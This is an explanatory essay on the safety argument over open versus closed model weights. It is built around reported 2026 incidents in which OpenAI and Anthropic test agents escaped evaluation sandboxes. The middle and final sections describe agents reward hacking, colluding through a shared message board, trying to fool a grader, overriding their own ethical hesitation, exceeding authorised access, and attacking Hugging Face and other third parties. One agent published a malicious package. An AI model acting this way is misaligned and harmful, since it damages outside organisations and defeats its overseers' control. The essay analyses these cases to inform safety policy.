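# What incidents involving proprietary AI models show about the open versus closed weights safety argument

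## Open weights, closed weights and the two safety arguments

The debate over open and closed AI models is about who should hold a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine its output for a given input. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the weights for everyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

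Supporters of closed weights and supporters of open weights both appeal to safety. OpenAI has argued since 2020 that a developer who keeps the weights can step in when someone abuses the model. Advocates of release answer that outsiders need to be able to examine powerful models, and that people who defend computer systems need strong models they can run themselves. The debate became much more intense in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. The agents ran on closed models operated by their own developer, a situation that the usual argument for closed models hardly covers.

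### What it means to hold the weights

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model, also called "proprietary" or "API-gated", stay with the developer and its partners. Customers get hosted access to a closed model, which means it runs on servers that the provider controls. They use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, which a true open-source release would include.

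"Open" and "closed" are also coarser than the options developers actually have. The following scale condenses one that Bengio and colleagues use.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Who has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | Nothing | The developer |
| Website or app | Type requests | The developer |
| API | Send requests from other software | The developer |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train a customised version on the provider's servers | The developer |
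| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | Anyone |
| Fully open source | Also use the training data and code | Anyone |

Fine-tuning, in the fourth row, means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model to draft legal documents or take medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and other people can use it to teach the model to stop refusing.

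A provider's production safeguards, the protections around a model when customers use it, are refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. Many of the filters are classifiers, which are separate automated systems that read a request or a draft answer and can block it. Refusals come from the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets them too. The other safeguards run on the provider's systems. Someone who downloads the weights gets them only if the developer packages them as well, and even then can leave them switched off.

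### The case for closure

OpenAI (2020) made an early case for closed weights when it opened an API to sell access to its language model GPT-3. The company gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for its research, the models were too big and expensive for most outsiders to run, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse, which made this kind of release feel "inherently safer". Developers and researchers have since expanded the third reason into five claims. It is useful to consider these separately because an incident can count against one without weakening the others.

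The simplest safety argument for closed weights is that a provider can screen requests. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, where a classifier can block the request or the answer. The developer of an open-weight model can publish the same classifier alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can trivially disable it. As for how well screening works, Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made progress against attempts to bypass safeguards, but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

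A provider can also monitor its users and ban them. Customers have accounts, so the provider can check who they are and look for suspicious patterns across requests that would each seem harmless alone. OpenAI (2024) gave the best-known example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that was then studying open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected and disrupted several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. This is a good argument that closed weights help a provider notice hackers and cut them off, but OpenAI offered no evidence in the comment about what the hackers did after losing access.

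The third claim is that outsiders cannot strip the safeguards out of a closed model. They can do this cheaply when the weights are open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed roughly a hundred examples to undo a model's safety training.

Even training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Developers have tried to make open models resist such tampering, but researchers reversed those defences with fewer than 100 examples, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

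Keeping dangerous material out of the training data holds up better, by a factor of about ten on one measure that Bengio and colleagues cite. It seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, such as the biology relevant to weapons. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. They also concede that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing safeguards burdensome.

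But if a provider sells fine-tuning, customers can also alter a closed model without seeing its weights, and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way. So the third claim holds only as far as the provider withholds or polices fine-tuning.

Fourth, a developer can correct or withdraw a hosted model, and a change on the server reaches every user at once. With open weights, a fix works only if the people running the model choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) draws this contrast in nearly the same terms. Casper and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which will stop many casual users but not a motivated person who has saved the file or knows someone who has.

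Finally, a developer can widen access in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published larger and larger versions of GPT-2 while it looked for signs of abuse. In 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model first to a handful of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar scheme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). GPT-2 is an odd example for advocates of closure, because OpenAI ended up publishing the full weights. An open-weight developer can also stage a release by offering hosted access first, as Casper and colleagues recommend, but keeping the weights closed lets a developer go back a stage.

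### The letter of July 24, 2026

In the month of the Hugging Face break-in, the Trump administration was also weighing action against models like Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On July 24 a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

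Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, counted 25 companies as initial signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By the end of the day there were 32, including OpenAI, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Google joined over the weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the total at 235 by August 2, and Anthropic had still not signed.

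Most of the letter is about economics: cheaper models, more competition, and less dependence on one supplier. The safety argument takes up a couple of paragraphs and has three parts.

One safety argument for open weights is that outsiders can inspect a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. The signatories compare this with open-source software, which many programmers can check. The argument has some merit, since researchers with the weights can run experiments that no API permits. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. But the comparison with software is loose, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line. Finding a flaw in a published model also doesn't repair the copies already in use.

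The signatories also argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength to detect and simulate attacks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a closed model's guardrails can obstruct this work, and cites Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model when closed ones refused much of its analysis of the break-in. This is probably the strongest part of the case, but it doesn't strictly require open weights. A provider could give vetted defenders a less restricted version of a closed model, though the provider would then decide who counts as a defender.

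The remaining argument is about single points of failure. If a few closed models provide most of the world's advanced AI, a breach or breakdown at one company affects everyone who relies on it. A popular open-weight model protects its users from an outage at the provider, but it can still spread a common weakness because developers who build on it inherit its flaws, as Bengio and colleagues note.

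The signatories conclude that relying solely on closed models is "not inherently safe", because such models can be breached or misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI signed the statement six years after calling API release "inherently safer". The two claims are compatible, because a closed model can be dangerous and still be less dangerous than it would be if its weights were published. Evidence that a closed model did harm shows that closed models can be unsafe, but it may be of very little use in estimating the "marginal risk" of release, which is the risk that releasing the weights would add beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

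The signatories describe the risks of open weights as "real and distinct", and concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They largely accept the fourth claim for closure, but they oppose prohibition as the remedy.

### Amodei's reply

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a July 27 post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that barring American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to prevent attacks, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

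Amodei does think that releasing a model's weights can add risk, because guardrails are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and the weights can't be withdrawn. He proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and that China would have to take part.

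He disagrees most sharply with the signatories over whether broad access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. That is a serious objection to the general claim that access favours defenders, but the signatories were writing about cyberattacks, so the two sides are partly discussing different threats. Software is arguably different from biology because the model that finds a flaw can also help write the patch.

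The proposal also has a gap, because a test before release comes after training and much internal use. The test itself can also go wrong, as when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during one. An earlier essay by Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, partly fills this gap by calling for prompt reporting of safety incidents and strong security for weights.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that each side's position suits its business. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold, while Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips.

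The US government has so far followed neither side closely. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that a voluntary federal review of advanced models would leave out open-weight models, although Amodei wanted both kinds tested. By November, the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models instead of imposing new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

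### Harm from outsiders and harm from the developer

The safety argument for closed weights is mostly about third-party misuse, meaning harm from outsiders who deliberately misuse a model. In its 2020 announcement, OpenAI focused on customers who might use GPT-3 for spam, harassment or disinformation. By 2024 the company was citing more serious threats, including state hackers and biological threats, but the danger still came mainly from people outside the company.

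First-party risk is the risk of harm, intended or not, from what a developer does with its own model in training, testing, internal use or its own products. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the models were trying to cheat on an evaluation, and no malicious customer was involved.

The five claims look quite different when a developer runs its own model. The developer is then in much the same position as a stranger who has downloaded an open model, because it has the weights and decides which safeguards to switch on. It may have good reasons to leave some off. To learn what a malicious user could get out of a model, a developer has to test it without its usual refusals, and OpenAI said in 2024 that it already modified models in some of its risk tests. There is also no customer account to ban, and internal testing happens before a staged release begins. The developer can still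 stop the model, which is a considerable advantage over open weights, but this depends on someone at the company noticing that something is wrong.

Theft of the weights is a separate danger, and it matters to the argument because all five claims assume that the weights stay where the developer put them. A thief gets everything that a downloader of an open model gets, possibly from a more capable model, and lacks the developer's legal and commercial reasons for caution. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warn that data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

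Some harms are caused by neither the original developer nor a malicious outsider. For example, a hospital could fine-tune an open-weight model on ordinary patient notes and accidentally weaken its refusals.

Closed developers did pay some attention to their own conduct. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI pledged not to train models it rated a "Critical" risk unless it could reduce the risk, and it listed autonomous operation among the dangers it tested for. But a developer that planned to publish its weights could make the same pledge, because the pledge concerns how a company should treat any dangerous model it builds.

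## OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Over a few days in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's live systems. AI agents are models connected to software that lets them run commands over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI took about a week to find out that the agents were its own. The break-in is a useful test of the case for closed weights because no outsider took part.

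Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, chiefly a technical report it published on August 26. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction, and staff from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. The accounts agree on the main events but differ somewhat on the agents' goals.

### What the test measured

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many flaws only crash a program, and getting from a crash to control of the machine takes considerable skill. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) has 898 tasks built from real flaws in everyday programs, the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers, and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent gets the software and an input that triggers the flaw. It has to retrieve a secret string,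 called a flag, that it should be able to reach only by running code without permission. A second AI system then reads the record of the agent's work to check that it used the intended flaw and not an easier route.

Within a two-hour limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. GLM-5.1, the only open-weight model in the comparison, solved four. Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved only seven and twelve, so in May 2026 a few models were well ahead of all the others, open or closed.

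Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards disabled, and OpenAI did much the same in July. It switched off the classifiers that block customers' hacking requests and reduced the models' refusals. Refusals and blocked requests would have hidden how much the models could do. Testing without safeguards is reasonable, but it means the safety of everyone outside depends almost entirely on the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where the agents work.

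OpenAI's sandbox had no direct connection to the internet. Agents needed to install ordinary software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, which OpenAI hosted on its own servers. Artifactory could connect to the internet to fetch packages, and many agents shared it. The agents eventually exploited both features.

### Two months of warnings

The problem began in training, well before the July tests. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried to break into Artifactory to get a connection. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same server asking for a copy. More agents found the notes and began to write their own, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep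 apart were soon using Artifactory as a message board.

On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around this time, an internal team noticed that an agent was using the message board and that agents had gone online when they shouldn't have, but training continued. OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" experimental model on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new model, which later led the attack on Hugging Face, had access to the same server, including the messages that earlier agents had left there.

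By June 26, agents taking ExploitGym had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on July 4.

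On July 5 responders found an administrator account that agents had created, along with other signs that the agents controlled the server. They shut the server down and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, reported it to JFrog and started a rebuilt server, which incidentally erased the message board. On July 7 OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

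OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident weren't aware of the message board or its significance. But the staff who answered the June 27 alert had already identified the board. The information probably never passed between the two groups, so the security team treated the July 5 incident as a compromised server. They repaired the server and then gave the same kind of agents access to it again. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* led with this admission and also reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company.

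### The break-in

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the restarted tests. Each was supposed to work alone, and some ran for days. By July 8 agents had found another way to reach the internet through Artifactory and had set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. On July 9 they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the internet, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised.

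On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked into a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets to extract secrets from its servers and then run commands on them. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

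The agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that run Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions the agents took from July 9 to 13, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

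The harm to Hugging Face's customers was small considering how much access the agents had. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, whose names suggest a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. They also changed one private code repository and proposed an edit to the company's software that nobody merged. The harm seems to have been limited because the agents were only looking for material about a test. An attacker with the same access and a different goal could have done far more damage.

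Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security system, which uses language models to sort alerts, flagged a pattern that led staff to the agents. The company had cut off the agents' access by July 13. It used an open-weight model for the forensic work before announcing the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The attack came from closed models run by OpenAI, which had made them, but Hugging Face did not know that at that point. It supposed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. Years of debate about open weights had led people to expect one of those two.

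### How OpenAI found out

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory.

By then agents were also attacking OpenAI's research systems. This attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but it finally raised the alarm. Agents gained administrator access to a group of research machines and read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and access credentials, including some that belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. According to OpenAI, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents read the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Although staff took the alert seriously, the agents had about five and a half hours to keep working after it.

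On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to an attack on its own systems. It had also found OpenAI's server name during its investigation. The two companies realised they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

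In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of July 19, but Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's alert. The announcement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its own systems. It also described the main model as a "pre-release model", which suggested that OpenAI planned to release it. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

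### Why the agents attacked

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Most reward hacking is minor, as when a model looks up an answer on a public website, but in this case several conditions combined to make it much more serious.

One was that many of the tasks were probably impossible. Some flaws can't be turned into an attack, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had a lot of time to look for alternatives, because OpenAI let some of them reason far longer than its commercial products allow. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to find the board.

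Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's July announcement had said they wanted the answers, but within hours of the message board's creation, agents had worked out from public information how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI system to check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent most of their effort on ways to fool this checker.

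OpenAI's version of the test had no such checker. The agents could have submitted their generated flags on the first day and received full marks, so the attack did not improve their scores. Removing the incentive to attack would not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the incentive.

Training is another likely cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The company reviewed old training runs and found that it had sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a security hole in the test setup, copied the original through it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post using an interface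 with no such option, and it took full control of its machine to do so. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model.

OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack. A rising trend in one training run is weaker evidence than an experiment comparing a model trained with the faulty rewards to one trained without them. Still, the faulty rewards are the natural explanation, because a model that has earned rewards by breaking out of its environment when a task is broken will plausibly try it again on a test full of broken tasks.

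The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, although in training it was supposed to do so through an official tool. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of those that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began.

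Many of these agents had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. Other agents read the board and declined to join. So the models could often recognise that they were doing something wrong, but a message from another agent was enough to make most of them continue anyway.

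OpenAI was already using automated monitors that might have caught the break-in early. The monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI ran them on many models in training and on its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

That is believable, because the agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing. But the claim was made in hindsight, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. The people who received the June 27 alert understood a good deal of what was happening and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule seems at least as important as the monitors.

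OpenAI initially saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but its view changed as it learned more. By September, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company had concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks, and that security breaches are only one way such behaviour can cause harm. Better sandboxes would help with security, but they do less about a model that keeps looking for ways out.

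### The outside investigation

Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in their data. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning, and interviewed nine researchers in depth. This is much more access than outsiders usually get to a failure inside an AI company.

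The investigation also had limits that matter for the argument about closed weights. OpenAI chose the period studied, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. That leaves out the events of May, most of the missed warnings, and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. Outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI to learn why staff let the June run continue and whether the production classifiers would have worked.

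OpenAI could remove anything non-public from the published findings. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from cuts they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit to a conflict that is hard to avoid in this kind of work, because they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

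Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. There was too much material for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and might conceivably have misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because they rest largely on server records and simple searches, but claims about the agents' motives deserve more caution.

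Complaints about secrecy had begun long before the reports came out. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more details. A day later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and said he had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

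The August reports only partly satisfied the critics. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the outside study covered a narrow range of dates, and that OpenAI's own report had less technical evidence than Hugging Face's and left out the prompt that the agents received. Wijk and colleagues did see the instructions, however, and report that these clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, so a careless prompt is unlikely to explain the attack.

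### How the case for closed weights held up

OpenAI had switched off request screening, so the incident is poor evidence about how well a provider can screen its customers. The company says its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this, but they think classifiers would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack.

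However, a classifier that flags work on ExploitGym will also flag an agent that is completing the test as intended, which is why OpenAI turned the classifiers off. The company's claim suggests that a customer would have had a hard time mounting the same attack through the API, but it does not help much with testing a model's hacking ability safely.

Two other production safeguards look more promising for that purpose. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and supporting software used in its commercial products, and found that attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also tried having a second model review risky actions before they happen, which would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, and it says attacks "can" fall by that factor, so the figure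 is presumably the best result rather than the typical one. Even if the results hold up, a developer of open-weight models could use the same measures in its internal tests, so they don't favour closed weights in particular.

Of the arguments for closed weights, this incident most weakens the one about monitoring. That argument usually assumes that whoever runs the servers knows what is happening on them, but for about two months OpenAI knew far too little. It had signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. It controlled the servers and stored the agents' reasoning, in which they openly described their plans. Hugging Face could see only the attack's effects on its own systems, yet it caught the agents first. The failure doesn't seem to show that OpenAI would also overlook a state-backed hacker using its API, because companies monitor customers' accounts with different tools.

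Closed weights also prevent outsiders from removing a model's safeguards, but that didn't matter here because OpenAI had removed them itself. Closed weights can also be stolen. OpenAI reported no loss of weights, but its agents gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and read hundreds of secrets. Human intruders with the same access might well have looked for the weights. OpenAI has since tightened access to its weights.

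The power to withdraw a model did prove useful. OpenAI shut down the main model's family and locked away the weights by July 23, then stopped all work on the model and its derivatives on July 25. On July 29, staff found another version from the same family still running. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on the market. The shutdown came more than a week after the harm to Hugging Face, so it could only prevent a repeat.

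OpenAI could not have recalled a published model in this way. But the main model was a prototype that only a small number of employees used. OpenAI could recall it because it had not yet been released, and open-weight developers can restrict access to their own unreleased prototypes just as easily.

The attack happened before the first stage of widening access to the models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to learn what safeguards its models would need before customers could use them. This testing was a reasonable precaution to protect the public, but it exposed Hugging Face to a danger that a customer release with full safeguards might not have posed.

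### What public weights would have changed

The break-in would almost certainly have happened even if OpenAI had a policy of publishing the weights of all its finished models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal prototype, whose release was never under consideration. A developer of open-weight models also has unfinished prototypes, needs to test them without refusals, and can build a sandbox with security flaws. The decisions that mattered were to let the run continue on June 27 and to restart the tests on July 7.

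GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5%, is a better test of the question because OpenAI sells access to it and could in principle have published its weights. One Sol agent reproduced the main attack and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Other Sol agents copied private evaluation data into public datasets. If the weights had been public, these events would probably have happened the same way. But anyone with enough hardware could then have run Sol as OpenAI ran it in July, with no classifiers and no provider able to cut off access.

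The incident supports the July 24 letter's warning that closed models can fail too. It also shows that a model of this kind, with its safeguards reduced, can help break into a real and reasonably well-defended company, which is a reason to be wary of publishing its weights. Anyone who cites the break-in as an argument for open weights has to explain why it would be safer for many more people to be able to run the same models with their safeguards reduced.

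It is harder to say how much risk publishing the weights would have added. Sol's agents used credentials and techniques posted by agents running on the more capable prototype, and OpenAI has not reported how far they would have got without that help. The attack also used a huge amount of computing power, which a criminal who downloaded the weights would have to pay for. Most criminals might not be able to afford an attack on this scale, though a government could.

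The answer also depends on what else attackers could download. GLM-5.1 solved four tasks, which suggests that publishing Sol's weights in the spring of 2026 would have given attackers capabilities they couldn't get from models already available to download. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If they do, keeping Sol's weights closed will protect people less.

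Delangue drew a different lesson in a comment that OpenAI included in its July announcement. He argued that AI safety won't be solved by "any single company working in secret", and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. He has a strong case on secrecy, given how many warnings stayed inside OpenAI. But publishing the weights of a finished model would not have revealed a compromised package server or an alert that staff had set aside. The outside investigators' findings came from transcripts, server records and conversations with employees. They could have used access to the main model to test how readily it behaves this way in other settings, but hosted access would have been enough.

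Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that policies built around release dates miss the risks from models that companies use only internally. She points out that the public knows about this attack because two companies chose to disclose it. Toner proposes running the usual pre-release tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on the best models a company has in house. This would cover prototypes like the one that led the attack, whatever the company planned to do with their weights. It would also mean more tests of powerful models with their safeguards off, so companies would need much better sandboxes than the one OpenAI was using in July.

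## Claude, Meta and Google models reach real systems during security tests

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests for similar escapes. Anthropic began reading old transcripts on July 23 and by the next day had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. It described them a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth, older case turned up in August.

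These incidents were much more ordinary than the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a crowd of agents, a message board and the use of an unknown software flaw to get online. In each of these cases, an agent working alone used an internet connection that people had left open by mistake. The incidents are therefore a better guide to what can go wrong in routine testing, which every developer of capable models has to do.

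### Tests that were supposed to be offline

Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests for Anthropic, created all four exercises. They were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a secret string. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them a live connection. Anthropic blames the error on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson said the company was still doing its own investigation.

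Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses with its commercial models. Unlike OpenAI in July, it had kept the models' own safety training in the first three cases it found, so the models could still have refused to attack a stranger's computer.

In the earliest case, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target by giving it the same network address as another machine, which made the task impossible. The model recognised this and tried to end the session, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried to quit seven more times but also kept looking for the flag, and eventually got into a machine belonging to an unrelated third party. There it found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

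In Claude Opus 4.7's test, the fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, the model failed to break into the intended target, found the real company's website and attacked that instead. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. The model had identified the site and its users as real in its reasoning, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable from the test network.

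The third model was an internal research prototype that Anthropic did not intend for general release. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, partway through the task. While searching for the target, the prototype reached the internet. It ran many checks on whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. After scanning about 9,000 addresses, it broke into one company's application and installed a script for controlling it remotely. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

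### Mythos 5 and the Python package

Anthropic considers the case involving Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. Early in the run, the model found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It also found instructions for the fictional company's developers to install a particular Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which developers install most Python software. If Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would presumably install it and run its code. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution.

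To publish on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed an account with an email address. The email providers it tried first required a phone number. The model spent hundreds of steps on this. It looked for free phone numbers, then for money to pay for one, which included trying to use other people's payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. It finally found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

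PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the security company's live database. The run timed out while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package.

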